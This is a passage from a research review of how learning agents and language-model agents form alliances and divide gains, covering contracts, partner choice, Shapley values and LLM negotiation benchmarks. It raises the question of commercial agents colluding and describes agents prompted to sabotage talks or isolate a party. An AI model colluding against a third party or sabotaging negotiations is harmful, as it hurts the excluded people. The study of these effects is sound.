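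Baker interprets this as two agents allying to keep the third from the food. Selfish learners faced the same shortage without producing the same pattern, which supports that reading. But death counts are indirect evidence, because they don't show whether an agent ever passed up a chance to turn on a weakened partner, the temptation that makes Oasis a test of alliances. Agents trained on fixed teams of two against one controlled the food more consistently and earned more, so there was room for better alliances. Learning was also slow, with every 1,000 training iterations using about 3.8 million episodes.

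### Modelling the other players

A third approach is to help an agent better predict what others will do. In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents that infer the others' goals from their moves, simulate what might follow and choose the action with the best expected result. In a hunting game, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join at least one other agent to catch a stag worth 10.

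In one variant, a greedy agent takes three times its partner's share. A modest agent that hunts a stag with the greedy one gets 2.5 points, while two modest agents hunting together get 5 each. Huang and colleagues show an episode of what they call an "alliance of the disadvantaged", in which the greedy agent starts between the two modest ones. The modest agents approach each other, move back and forth until the greedy agent guesses wrong, and then get away to hunt together.

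The episode illustrates partner choice well, but it is a single example, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often this happens. It also involves little trust, because both partners have to be at the stag and hunt together. The game then divides the reward automatically, so neither can use the other's help and keep the whole reward.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What the designer provides | What protects a partner |
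|---|---|---|
| Binding contracts | A channel for matching promises about specific actions | The environment blocks any other move |
| Contracts with fines | The same channel, a record of promises and forced practice at signing | A fine for breaking a promise |
| Random shared rewards | Access to every agent's reward during training | Learned retaliation |
| Modelling others' goals | A list of possible goals and a way to simulate the game | In the hunting example, the rules for catching and sharing a stag |

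None of these results shows that selfish learners form alliances unaided. Contract learners are selfish, but they have an enforcer. Baker's agents are stronger evidence that an alliance can hold without outside help, because they have no enforcer and play the original selfish game when tested. But in training their rewards often depended on each other's, and learners trained only on their own rewards failed in the same games. We can't assume that independently trained commercial agents would have either an enforcer or this kind of training, so these results don't establish whether such agents would collude.

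In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out another limitation of contracts over actions, which is that nobody will sign one to do an unrewarding job, such as cleaning a river so that others can harvest apples. Their contracts transfer reward between players instead. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation might earn each player −1, while defecting against a cooperator earns 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. If a contract transfers 1.5 from a defector to the other player, the defector and the cooperator both end up with −1.5, and cooperating becomes better whatever the other player does.

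Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and a single agent proposes them, every equilibrium without empty threats maximizes the total reward. The proposer keeps the entire gain, so the others are no better off than without a contract.

This doesn't solve the alliance dilemma, however, because any player can veto one of these contracts, and the player whom an alliance would exploit has good reason to. In Gifting the total reward is always 1, so a guarantee that agents will maximize the total doesn't determine who allies with whom. A contract between two players against a third works only if the third can't veto it.

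### Contracts and partner choice since 2025

More recent work on contracts has mostly made them more flexible. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lets each agent propose its next action, look at the combined plan and decide whether to commit. The plan binds only if everyone commits. Each agent also learns how its proposals affect the others' willingness to accept, so the method combines contracts with modelling other players.

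Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents using the reward-transfer method of Christoffersen and colleagues ended in mutual defection, although its developers had reported full cooperation in the same kind of game. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a hand-picked set of contracts, which suggests that the earlier success depended heavily on the designer's choice of contracts. In a game about contributing to a common fund, Zhu and colleagues' agents agreed on more than 99% of joint proposals, even in groups of ten. But because this method also requires unanimous consent, it produces cooperation by everyone and can't produce an alliance against an unwilling player.

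Language-model agents can write their own contracts, so a designer doesn't have to list the possible contracts in advance. In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent drafts a contract and the group chooses one by approval voting. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) found that agents who negotiated their own contracts could reach better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading allowed. The agents still rely on something to enforce the contracts.

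*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "coalition" in a different sense, to mean groups of units within one StarCraft army that fight a common enemy. These units have to coordinate, but they have no reason to betray each other.

Other researchers have studied whether choosing one's partners can take the place of a contract. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), for instance, describes learners with a separate neural network for selecting opponents. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove when partner choice can help simple gradient learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population ends up defecting. The more promising rule keeps a pair together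 only if both players have just cooperated. Let $b$ be the value of having a partner who cooperates and $c$ the extra reward for defecting. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(x)-2c,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance across the population in how likely agents are to cooperate. Cooperating costs $c$ in each round, and its benefit is a better chance of keeping a cooperative partner. If all agents are equally cooperative, a new partner is no worse than the old one and there is nothing to gain. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so by this formula $b$ has to be more than eight times $c$ in a two-round episode. (Russell and colleagues mention only the weaker requirement of four times.) Longer episodes relax the condition, and even then the population doesn't reach full cooperation.

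This is a reason to be careful with self-play, because identical copies have no variance and so partner choice can't start cooperation among them, however good the selection rule. Baker's finding about earlier versions supports this caution. So does a result in Gemp and colleagues' overview, that agents trained in populations with mixed social preferences developed better and more general policies than those trained in uniform ones. The proof covers pairs in a prisoner's dilemma, not alliances against a third player. Still, before concluding that learners won't ally, researchers could run an easy check by training them alongside agents that differ in how readily they cooperate.

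## Comparing learned payoff splits with the Shapley value

When agreements are binding, the open question is how agents divide the gains. Bachrach and colleagues asked whether agents that each pursue their own reward end up with fair shares, as defined by the Shapley value, and concluded that they come close on most boards. The match is real, but several other division rules would give very similar shares.

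Each game has five agents and a quota of 15. The agents' weights come from a normal distribution centred on 6, and a set of weights with its quota is called a board. The main design uses 150 boards for training and 50 for testing, with 500,000 training games, and leaves out boards on which all five agents have equal power. Every agent can see all the weights.

### Two ways to negotiate

The first protocol, Propose-Accept, works as follows:

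1. The game picks an agent at random to propose.
2. The proposer divides the prize in whole units. The agents with a share above zero form the team, and their weights must reach the quota.
3. The other team members accept or decline. If they all accept, the game pays out the shares and ends.
4. If anyone declines, a new round begins with a fixed probability $p$. Otherwise the game ends and everyone gets nothing.

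The second protocol, Team-Patches, takes place on a 15-by-15 grid with three coloured patches. The agents start in the middle. At each step, an agent can move, turn or change the share it demands. The game ends as soon as the agents on one patch have a total weight of at least 15 and their demands add up to no more than the prize. Each agent on that patch gets what it demanded, and any remainder is lost. If no group has met these conditions after 100 steps, all five agents get nothing.

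### The board with weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9

One board from the paper shows that an agent's power need not be proportional to its weight. No agent can win alone, but any three can win together. The pairs with weights 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 7 and 9, and 8 and 9 can also win. If the agents join one at a time, the second or third to arrive therefore always completes the winning team.

The agent with weight 9 completes a team as the second arrival if 6, 7 or 8 came first. Each of these three cases covers six orders, for a total of 18. It completes a team as the third arrival if the first two were a losing pair. Five losing pairs exclude it, and each covers four orders, which adds 20. Its Shapley value is therefore 38/120. The agent with weight 5 is in no winning pair, so it can complete a team only as the third arrival, after 6 and 7 or after 6 and 8. Its value is 8/120. The agents with weights 6,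 7 and 8 get 18/120, 28/120 and 28/120, respectively.

The Shapley values are 6.7%, 15%, 23.3%, 23.3% and 31.7%, while the agents' shares of the total weight are 14.3%, 17.1%, 20%, 22.9% and 25.7%. The agents with weights 7 and 8 have the same Shapley value because they can win with the same partners.

The paper's sample ending for this board uses Team-Patches and a prize of 7 units. The agents with weights 7 and 8 meet on the red patch, demand 3 and 4 units, and take the whole prize. The agents with weights 6 and 9 meet on the blue patch and also have enough weight, but they demand 4 units each, which exceeds the prize by 1, so even the strongest agent, with weight 9, gets nothing. The agent with weight 5 is alone on the green patch.

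Two separate teams could each have met the quota because it is less than half of the total weight of 35. This can't happen under majority rule in a parliament. The game pays only the first team to agree, so speed matters, but the Shapley value doesn't account for it.

### What the agents learned

To compare learned shares with the Shapley value, Bachrach and colleagues trained and evaluated agents on the same 20 boards. They averaged each agent's winnings over 200 runs of 5,000 games in Propose-Accept, and over 100 runs of 1,000 games in Team-Patches. In scatter plots of these averages against the Shapley values, most points lie close to the line of exact agreement under both protocols. The paper gives no correlation coefficient. Because the agents were trained on these boards, the plots don't show whether the match would hold on new ones.

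The fit was worst on boards with very unequal power. Strong agents still earned more than weak ones there, but the gap was smaller than the Shapley value predicts. The fit improved when the researchers also included boards with equal power, which reduced the standard deviation of the weights from 1.65 to 1.1. This improvement is weak evidence for the Shapley value, because agents that ignored the weights would also average about 20% each on equal-power boards.

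Two tests count against the explanation that the agents deviated from the Shapley value because they couldn't work out who was powerful. In the first, the researchers trained a neural network smaller than the agents' own on the correct Shapley values, and it learned to predict them accurately from weights and quotas. In the second, they trained new agents that could see everyone's Shapley value throughout the game, and the deviation stayed the same.

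This result is less surprising given that the agents had no reason to aim for the Shapley value. Garrido-Merchán explains that the value measures what each agent contributes on average, not what it can insist on. A selfish learner benefits from its contribution only if the protocol lets it use that contribution to get a better offer.

The heaviest agent's share in Team-Patches also depended on where it started, although its Shapley value did not. The researchers kept two patches and moved this agent's starting point from the edge of a patch to ten squares away, while the others started fairly close to one. Its average share dropped markedly with distance because the others had time to agree before it arrived.

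### The comparison with scripted bots

Bachrach and colleagues also tested whether the learners were competent negotiators. They compared what a learner earned in a group of five learners with what a scripted bot earned in the same seat among four learners. One bot offered shares in proportion to weights, and another in proportion to Shapley values. Learners averaged 0.203 of the prize, the weight bot 0.178 and the Shapley bot 0.185.

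The first figure, 0.203, can't be an evenly weighted average over all five seats, because five such shares add up to 1.015 and the agents can't win more than the whole prize. Either some seats counted for more than others or the figure contains an error. The paper describes putting the bot in each position in turn, which should have weighted the seats equally. If the learners' true average was 0.2, they earned about 12% more than the weight bot and 8% more than the Shapley bot.

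The paper also contradicts itself about how the learners trained. According to one passage, they trained only with each other and stopped learning before they met a bot. But according to the description of this experiment, four learners trained alongside the bot for 500,000 games, which would let them learn its weaknesses. When the Shapley bot faced learners that had trained with the weight bot instead, it earned 0.188, only slightly more than it earned against learners that had trained with it. That suggests the learners gained little from knowing a particular bot, although the two bots share most of their weaknesses.

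Those weaknesses are considerable. Each bot chooses at random among the winning teams that include it. A bot with weight 9 on the board above would have 14 such teams to choose from, only three of them pairs, so it would usually share the prize with more partners than it needs. Each bot also turns down half of the offers that exactly match its own standard for a fair share. The researchers accept that better bots might beat the learners, and claim only that the learners negotiate sensibly, which the results support.

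### Why the match is weak evidence

The learned splits match the Shapley value in their average shares, so every game could still end with some agents excluded. Averaging over many runs could also hide lasting favouritism. If the same three agents always teamed up within each trained group, but which three varied between groups, every seat could average 20% across 200 groups even though two agents in each group never won anything. Reporting each group's shares separately would reveal this.

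These boards make it easy to match the Shapley value. Two weights near 6 add up to about 12 and three to about 18, so on a typical draw no pair can win, any three agents can, and all five have equal power. Many of the other boards differ only slightly from this. With weights of 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for example, the only winning pair is 7 and 8. The Shapley value gives these two agents 25% each and the others 16.7% each, so predicting 20% for everyone would be off by only 4 percentage points on average.

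Because agreements were binding, the study also can't show how agents would divide gains if a partner could take the money and leave.

### Equal splits can look like Shapley values

Suppose the agents followed a simple rule in which the proposer picks a random winning team with as few members as possible and offers an equal split, and everyone accepts. On the board with weights 5 to 9, the lightest agent would need two partners and the others only one. The table shows the average shares under this rule and others, as percentages of the prize.

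| Rule | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight | 14.3 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 25.7 |
| Shapley value | 6.7 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Equal split in a random smallest team | 6.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Bargaining equilibrium | 11.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Nucleolus | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The equal-split rule comes within 1.7 percentage points of every Shapley value. Agents following it could tell which teams had enough votes, but would never use their power to ask for a larger share. Power would affect only how often they got into a team.

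Something similar happened in a later study, *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (2023), in which Mak, Xu and colleagues trained three agents that represent delivery companies. The companies can save money by sharing routes, and the agents negotiate over who joins and how to divide the saving. They see the delivery locations but aren't told how much each coalition would save. As in Propose-Accept, proposers are chosen at random and a proposal needs the consent of everyone it includes.

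In one of their examples, all three companies together save 0.88. Companies 1 and 2 alone save 0.76, companies 1 and 3 save 0.24, and companies 2 and 3 save 0.01. Under an equal split, each company gets 0.29 if all three join, but companies 1 and 2 get 0.38 each if they leave out company 3. The Shapley values are about 0.46 for company 1, 0.34 for company 2 and 0.08 for company 3.

Early in training, proposers kept up to 90% of the saving. Responders then learned to reject such offers, and after 10,000 training rounds the agents proposed nearly equal splits and usually agreed at once. They chose the best coalition for the proposer 77% of the time, compared with 62% for a bot that always included everyone. Yet their payoffs correlated with the Shapley values, with an R² of 0.76 (1 is a perfect fit).

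Companies with small contributions usually got nothing, and the members of a coalition received nearly equal payoffs whatever they contributed, yet Mak and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to agree to fair outcomes. The correlation between Shapley values and actual payoffs probably comes partly from differences between cases in the total saving, since a larger saving raises both. In an earlier version of the project, *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the researchers imposed an equal split and the agents learned only whom to choose. The later agents arrived at nearly the same split on their own, as bargaining theory predicts for this game.

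### Comparing the learners with an equilibrium

Bachrach and colleagues calculated what bargaining theory predicts for a version of Propose-Accept with a known number of rounds. They worked backwards from the last round, as in the game with votes of 3, 2 and 2. Here, though, the prize is divided in whole units, so a proposer in the last round must give each partner one unit to get its consent.

Their worked example is equivalent to a game with weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5. With ten rounds, each heavy agent gets 31.5% and each light one 12.4%, compared with Shapley values of 30% and 13.3%. Across boards drawn the same way as the earlier ones, the equilibrium shares correlated strongly with the Shapley values. The researchers infer that the learned shares also correlate with the equilibrium shares, but they never compare the two directly. Both sets of shares could resemble the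 Shapley values and still differ from each other on the unequal boards, where the comparison matters most.

A fixed number of rounds is also the wrong model for these agents' game, because it could end at random after any rejection. If the chance of ending is small, the equilibrium shares in the same example are 28.6% and 14.3%.

The calculation for the board with weights 5 to 9 is short. Suppose again that the game almost always continues after a rejection. Let $w$ be what each of the four heavier agents expects to earn and $u$ what the lightest expects. A heavier agent can win with one partner, at a price of $w$. Adding the lightest agent never saves it from having to pay for a heavier one, so nobody includes the lightest agent. It earns something only when it proposes, one time in five, and then it has to pay two partners. Hence

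$$u=\tfrac15(1-2w),\qquad u+4w=1,$$

which gives $w=2/9$ and $u=1/9$. The heavier agents can choose partners in proportions that leave all four with the same average. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining*, prove that games of this type have only one set of expected payoffs when strategies have no memory. With a greater risk that the game ends, the lightest agent gets more, but the other four remain equal, with $2/(10-p)$ each.

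This board is therefore a clear test, because the Shapley value gives the agent with weight 9 more than twice as much as the agent with weight 6, while in equilibrium they should earn the same.

### Boards that would separate the rules

The next table gives the strongest agent's average percentage share on three boards, again when a rejection is unlikely to end the game.

| Weights and quota | Shapley value | Equilibrium | Equal split in a random smallest team |
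|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9; quota 15 | 31.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 5, 5, 6, 7, 8; quota 15 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1; quota 4 | 60.0 | 42.9 | 50.0 |

The equilibrium gives the strongest agent less than the Shapley value on all three boards, and the learners deviated from the Shapley value in the same direction on unequal boards. So perhaps they were bargaining well under the protocol, and the Shapley value was the wrong benchmark. There may be other explanations, such as agents forming larger teams than they need. Plotting the learned shares against the equilibrium, which is easy to compute for 20 boards, would largely settle the question.

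The third board is probably the best choice for a new experiment, because the predictions differ widely. *Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel* (Montero, 1999) analyses games of this kind, in which one strong player needs a single partner and the weak players can win without the strong player only if they all join together. The expected payoffs are the same whether every player is equally likely to propose or players with more votes propose more often. The game also has a human baseline, because Fréchette and colleagues ran it with students.

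Another test is to vary how often each agent proposes, which can change equilibrium shares but not the Shapley value. Montero (2006), in *Noncooperative foundations of the nucleolus in majority games*, shows that if players propose with probabilities equal to their nucleolus shares, the nucleolus is also an equilibrium outcome. The Shapley value lacks this property. With nucleolus proposal probabilities, the lightest agent on the board with weights 5 to 9 would never propose and would earn nothing, although its Shapley value would still be 6.7%.

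Individual games would be even more informative than averages. When the agents with weights 6 and 9 form a team, an equal split gives each half, a split by weight gives them 40% and 60%, and a split in proportion to Shapley values gives them 32% and 68%. In equilibrium, the proposer keeps about 78%, even if it is the agent with weight 6. A few hundred recorded agreements, each marked with its proposer, should be enough to distinguish these four splits.

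### Later learners

Chen, Yang and Su (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning with emergent communication for coalitional negotiation games*, rebuilt the DeepMind learner for three-player games and compared it with a new agent that has a memory of earlier rounds. They report payoffs and coalition sizes but not how closely the payoffs fit the Shapley value, so the study isn't a replication of the main result.

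Agents could also attach a short message to each proposal, consisting of three symbols with no fixed meaning. In games between learners, the share of agreements that left someone out rose from 65.75% without messages to 89.50% with them. The new agent earned more than its rivals, averaging 31.01 points out of 100 against 26.75 for the rebuilt learner when both could send messages. But two copies of the new agent played against one rival, so they may have done well partly by teaming up with each other. In games against scripted bots, messages did make this kind of teaming up more common. A high score in a coalition game can therefore reflect which other agents are playing as well as negotiating skill.

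Comparisons with the core need different games, because the core is empty on any board without a veto player. *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games* (2023) tests learning rules on 50 random task-allocation problems chosen because they have stable divisions. One of these rules is proven to reach the core, so its success shows that the procedure works but gives little evidence of what ordinary selfish learners would do. *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022) trains networks to predict Shapley values and a relaxed version of the core from a game's weights and quota, without any bargaining.

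Other recent systems build a solution concept into the agents. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* puts the nucleolus into the learning rule. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) gives language-model agents a procedure for estimating each other's contributions and negotiating payments based on the Shapley value. If these agents divide a reward by Shapley values, they have followed their procedure. An experimenter would have to remove the procedure and let them bargain to find out what they would agree on by themselves.

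## Having language models bargain over a surplus

A reinforcement learner can play hundreds of thousands of games to find out what others will accept, while a language-model agent usually has to work it out from the instructions. The result can therefore depend heavily on small choices by the experimenter, including the voting rule, who makes the offer, which payoffs the agents see and whether they have to do the arithmetic themselves. Very few experimenters have run the standard coalition games, such as the Baron-Ferejohn model, with language models, so most of the evidence comes from related games.

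### Majority rule and unanimity

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali compares two voting rules, with GPT-4.1 playing all three representatives. If a vote fails, every constituency gets a fallback payoff. In 12 games with conflicting interests, the representatives chose from eight plans, exactly one of which left everyone better off than the fallback. Ali ran two versions of the final offer under each rule. The agenda setter saw the other representatives' messages in one version and only the plans they had named in the other.

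| Final offers in the 12 games | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, to everyone's benefit | 0 | 2 |
| Passed, at one constituency's expense | 15 | 0 |
| No change from the fallback | 9 | 22 |

Majority rule let two representatives pass plans that left the third constituency worse off than if there had been no deal. This is harsher than exclusion in the Baron-Ferejohn model, where the player left out gets nothing, the same as if the players never agreed.

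Requiring unanimity prevented this harm, but mostly by blocking deals. The agenda setter put the only compromise to a final vote just twice in 24 attempts, and the other representatives never named it in their 24 counteroffers. So even when the rules required everyone's consent, the agents mostly failed to look for a plan that could pass. Across all 18 games in the study, including six in which interests were aligned, requiring unanimity raised the payoff of the worst-off constituency by about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

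### What the proposer sees

Ali then tested whether a proposer would do better if it could see how many constituencies each plan would benefit. This experiment used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and a simpler game under unanimity. There were four plans, including the fallback. The proposer's favourite plan helped two constituencies and hurt the third, and two other plans helped all three. The representative who stood to lose could publicly request a plan, after which the proposer made the only offer and all three voted. One game had these payoffs:

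| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered its favourite deal, which would have given it 77 points. The requesting party voted no, so everyone got the fallback, which gave the proposer 41 points. The other compromise would have given it 57.

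In each of 60 games, Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. Only one copy also received the number of constituencies that would gain from each plan. Mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 of the 60 games without these counts to 31 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). The voters, who were not given the counts, approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it.

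In a screening test, the model identified the best plan for its own constituency 11 times out of 12 and voted correctly in all 12 cases where its vote was decisive, so it had not simply misread the payoffs. It seems instead to have had trouble predicting how another party would vote, even though this took only one step of reasoning and that party had just said what it wanted.

Even with the counts, the proposer did not bargain especially well. Two of the four plans helped everyone, and the proposer offered one of them about half the time, roughly as often as it would have by choosing at random. Voters reliably followed their own payoffs, so the proposer's best choice was the compromise that gave it the higher payoff. It offered that plan 14 times with the counts and twice without them. In another 17 games with the counts, it offered the requested plan, which was good for the group but did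 not follow the instruction to maximize its own constituency's payoff.

Giving the requesting party control of the offer might have helped more than the counts did. That party named a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, so a rule that put its request straight to a vote would have offered one every time, though Ali didn't test this rule.

These results show that majority rule can produce harmful exclusion among language-model agents and that a simple display can prevent many failed agreements, but not how common either effect is. Ali compared the voting rules using one model and tested the counts using another, only under unanimity. The same model played all three roles in each game. In the games with Qwen, the payoff table determined who would lose from the proposer's favourite plan. The proposer could decide whether to exclude someone but not whom, so the experiment doesn't show how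 these agents choose partners.

### Negotiating with secret scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes an older and more complex test in which the payoffs are secret. It is adapted from an exercise for teaching people to negotiate. Six parties discuss five issues in a project such as an airport. Each party has its own scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's leader and the party that provides the budget, so each of those two has a veto.

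A smaller, made-up game shows how the scoring works. Four parties negotiate over an airport's size and its public funding. A deal requires agreement from the developer, the ministry and at least one of the other two.

| Party | Small | Large | Low funding | High funding | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Ministry | 30 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 55 |
| Environmental group | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
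| Union | 10 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 65 |

A large airport with low funding gives the developer 60 + 10 = 70, the ministry 100, the union 70 and the environmental group 0, and it passes without the environmental group. A large airport with high funding also passes, but the developer gets 100 and the ministry 60. A small airport always fails, because either the developer or the ministry falls short of its minimum. The developer and the ministry can still bargain over the level of funding, but the environmental group will be left out because of how the scores were set.

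In the full game, the agents take 24 turns to comment and propose deals, and then the project's leader makes the final proposal. GPT-4, the best model that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested, reached a passing deal in 81% of games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. Only 33% of GPT-4's games ended in a deal that met all six minimums, so nearly half ended in a deal that left one party below its minimum. GPT-4 still did better than random choice among the 55 deals that could pass, since only 12 of them met all six minimums.

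Abdelnabi and colleagues also told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. In one version, they told an agent to isolate a particular party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose and others might support. The targeted party scored lower in the final deal. So an agent can help exclude another when told to, but this experiment doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

### What the replication found

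Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the tests with more models. They confirmed that greedy agents held out for higher scores and that the targeted party did worse. The effect on agreement was less consistent. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal.

| Agents' instructions | GPT-4, original study | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
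|---|---|---|---|
| All compromise | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Project leader is greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Environmental party is greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| One agent sabotages, no set target | 63 | 90 | 85 |

A greedy leader lowered the agreement rate for all three models, but with about 20 games per condition, the drop from 55% to 45% could easily be chance. A greedy environmental party lowered it only for GPT-4. This suggests that greed does the most damage when the greedy party makes the final offer. However, the leader also has a veto, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two powers.

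Carrasco Pollo and colleagues were more critical of the games as a way of ranking models. Mistral-Small reached a deal in 80% of the original games but in none of those in another version, where GPT-4o mini reached one in 55%. The supposedly varied scenarios were all construction projects, including ten new ones that GPT-4 generated from the original instructions. In their replication, the researchers also found errors in the scoring program, one of which counted an earlier proposal as the final deal when the leader's last message was invalid.

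The most damaging comparison may be with a simple script in which each party takes an earlier proposal and improves it for itself, one issue at a time, until it reaches its minimum. In the original game, the script produced a passing deal 63% of the time and a unanimous one 47% of the time. GPT-4 reached more deals but left someone out more often. In one of the other games, the script satisfied all six parties 70% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Asking for no more than one needs evidently works well in these games, so a high score isn't strong evidence of sophisticated bargaining.

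The original game is now almost too easy to test newer models. Two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached passing deals in 95% and 90% of games, and unanimous deals in 55% and 65%. GPT-4's failures in 2023 are therefore weak evidence about current agents, although researchers can still make the games harder by raising the minimum each party will accept.

### Who does the arithmetic

When Abdelnabi and colleagues stopped instructing GPT-4 agents to calculate their own score for every earlier proposal before replying, the rate of passing deals rose from 45% to 81%. Perhaps the calculation drew the agents' attention to deals that were good for themselves. In the replication, removing the same step made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's rate went from 60% to 55%, and Qwen2.5-72B's stayed at 90%. Experimenters who compare models under one set of instructions may therefore be measuring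 which model those instructions suit.

Sometimes a language model sets a game's payoffs rather than playing the game. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn position papers into games. Although the title refers to real negotiation data, the papers come from an exercise in which participants role-played countries in climate talks. GPT-5.2 extracted what each country wanted to secure or avoid, and any misreading could affect the payoffs.

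In these games, two players at a time agree on irreversible commitments that can help or hurt everyone else. The players are planning programs that are given each other's payoffs, so the results don't show how language models negotiate. In the five climate games, a program that predicted others would carry out credible threats raised the total payoff by 26.6 points compared with no negotiation. A program that assumed its own goals would be met anyway, and so gave most weight to the harm in each deal, lowered the total by 82.7 points.

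The benchmark by Benac and colleagues measures the total gain over all players but doesn't report each player's gain or loss. This is a serious omission for a study of coalitions, because a deal that enriches two countries at a third's expense can still raise the total.

The scorer can also compute a division of credit after the fact, without the models bargaining over it. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports Shapley values for pairs of models that work on tasks together. GPT-5 averaged 0.932 alone, but its Shapley value was 0.668 when it worked with a smaller model.

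### Comparing models with people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then ran language models and specially written Bayesian agents from the same starting positions for a direct comparison. Each player begins with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while the value of any other colour differs between players and is secret. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, the first can trade a blue chip for the second's green one, which gains the first player $0.30 and the second $0.40.

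Each player makes three offers during the game. The Bayesian agents start with a probability for every set of values the others might have, rule out the sets that conflict with what the others accept or reject, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain and language models 62%, but they bargained differently. People tended to propose balanced trades, while GPT-4o made more generous offers, which other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions, even though other players often rejected their demanding offers.

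The groups were never mixed, so we don't know whether GPT-4o's generosity would have worked well with people or whether they would have exploited it. The models also date from 2024. Asking them to generate several offers and choose the best one didn't change their behaviour much. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the same pattern. In its conquest game with private negotiations, language models accepted deals without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people.

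Chip trading is not coalition formation, however, because a trade between two players takes nothing from the third and doesn't need a majority. The proposer also can't choose a partner. If both of the other players accept, one is chosen at random. The study is therefore better evidence about how generous offers are than about who gets left out.

A later experiment used a proper majority game but no language models. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, and any two members of a group could reach an agreement. Other players saw each person labelled as human or AI. In mixed groups, people with the AI label earned about 18% less.

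People labelled as AI belonged to the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for those labelled as human. When they were included, they earned £0.87 on average instead of £1.00. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap in average earnings to these smaller payoffs and 29% to exclusion. Telling players that the AI represented a human did not clearly reduce the gap. Experiments that put language models into a game with people should therefore vary the label separately from the type of player, because otherwise a model may appear to bargain badly when people are offering it less.

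### Teaching a model how to divide

*Shapley-Coop* uses a game called Escape Room to compare agents that follow its full procedure with agents that get less help. Two agents each choose a lever or a door. If they choose differently, the agent at the lever loses 1 and the agent at the door gains 10. Otherwise both lose 1. Cooperation produces 9 in total, but the agent at the lever needs compensation. Under the Shapley value each gets 4.5, so the agent at the door transfers 5.5 to the other.

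| What the DeepSeek-V3 agents had | Result |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | Consistently failed to cooperate |
| Ordinary negotiation | Cooperated occasionally |
| Prompts to consider how their actions affect others and propose compensation | Cooperated, but often divided the gain unfairly |
| The full procedure, including calculated contributions | Cooperated and divided the gain close to the Shapley value |

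Only the first two rows show how the agents behave without being taught to share. The third suggests that prompting them to cooperate is easier than prompting them to divide the gain evenly, since the first to reach an agreement could take a disproportionate share.

It isn't clear that the agents with the full procedure used the Shapley value. The two agents have identical options, so the Shapley value gives the same result as an equal split. The printed formula for the final calculation is also wrong. It should average what an agent adds to every possible group, but it uses what the agent adds to the full group each time. If neither agent can earn anything alone, the formula gives each of them the entire 9, for a total of 18. An even division must then have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the negotiation or from a program that didn't follow the printed formula.

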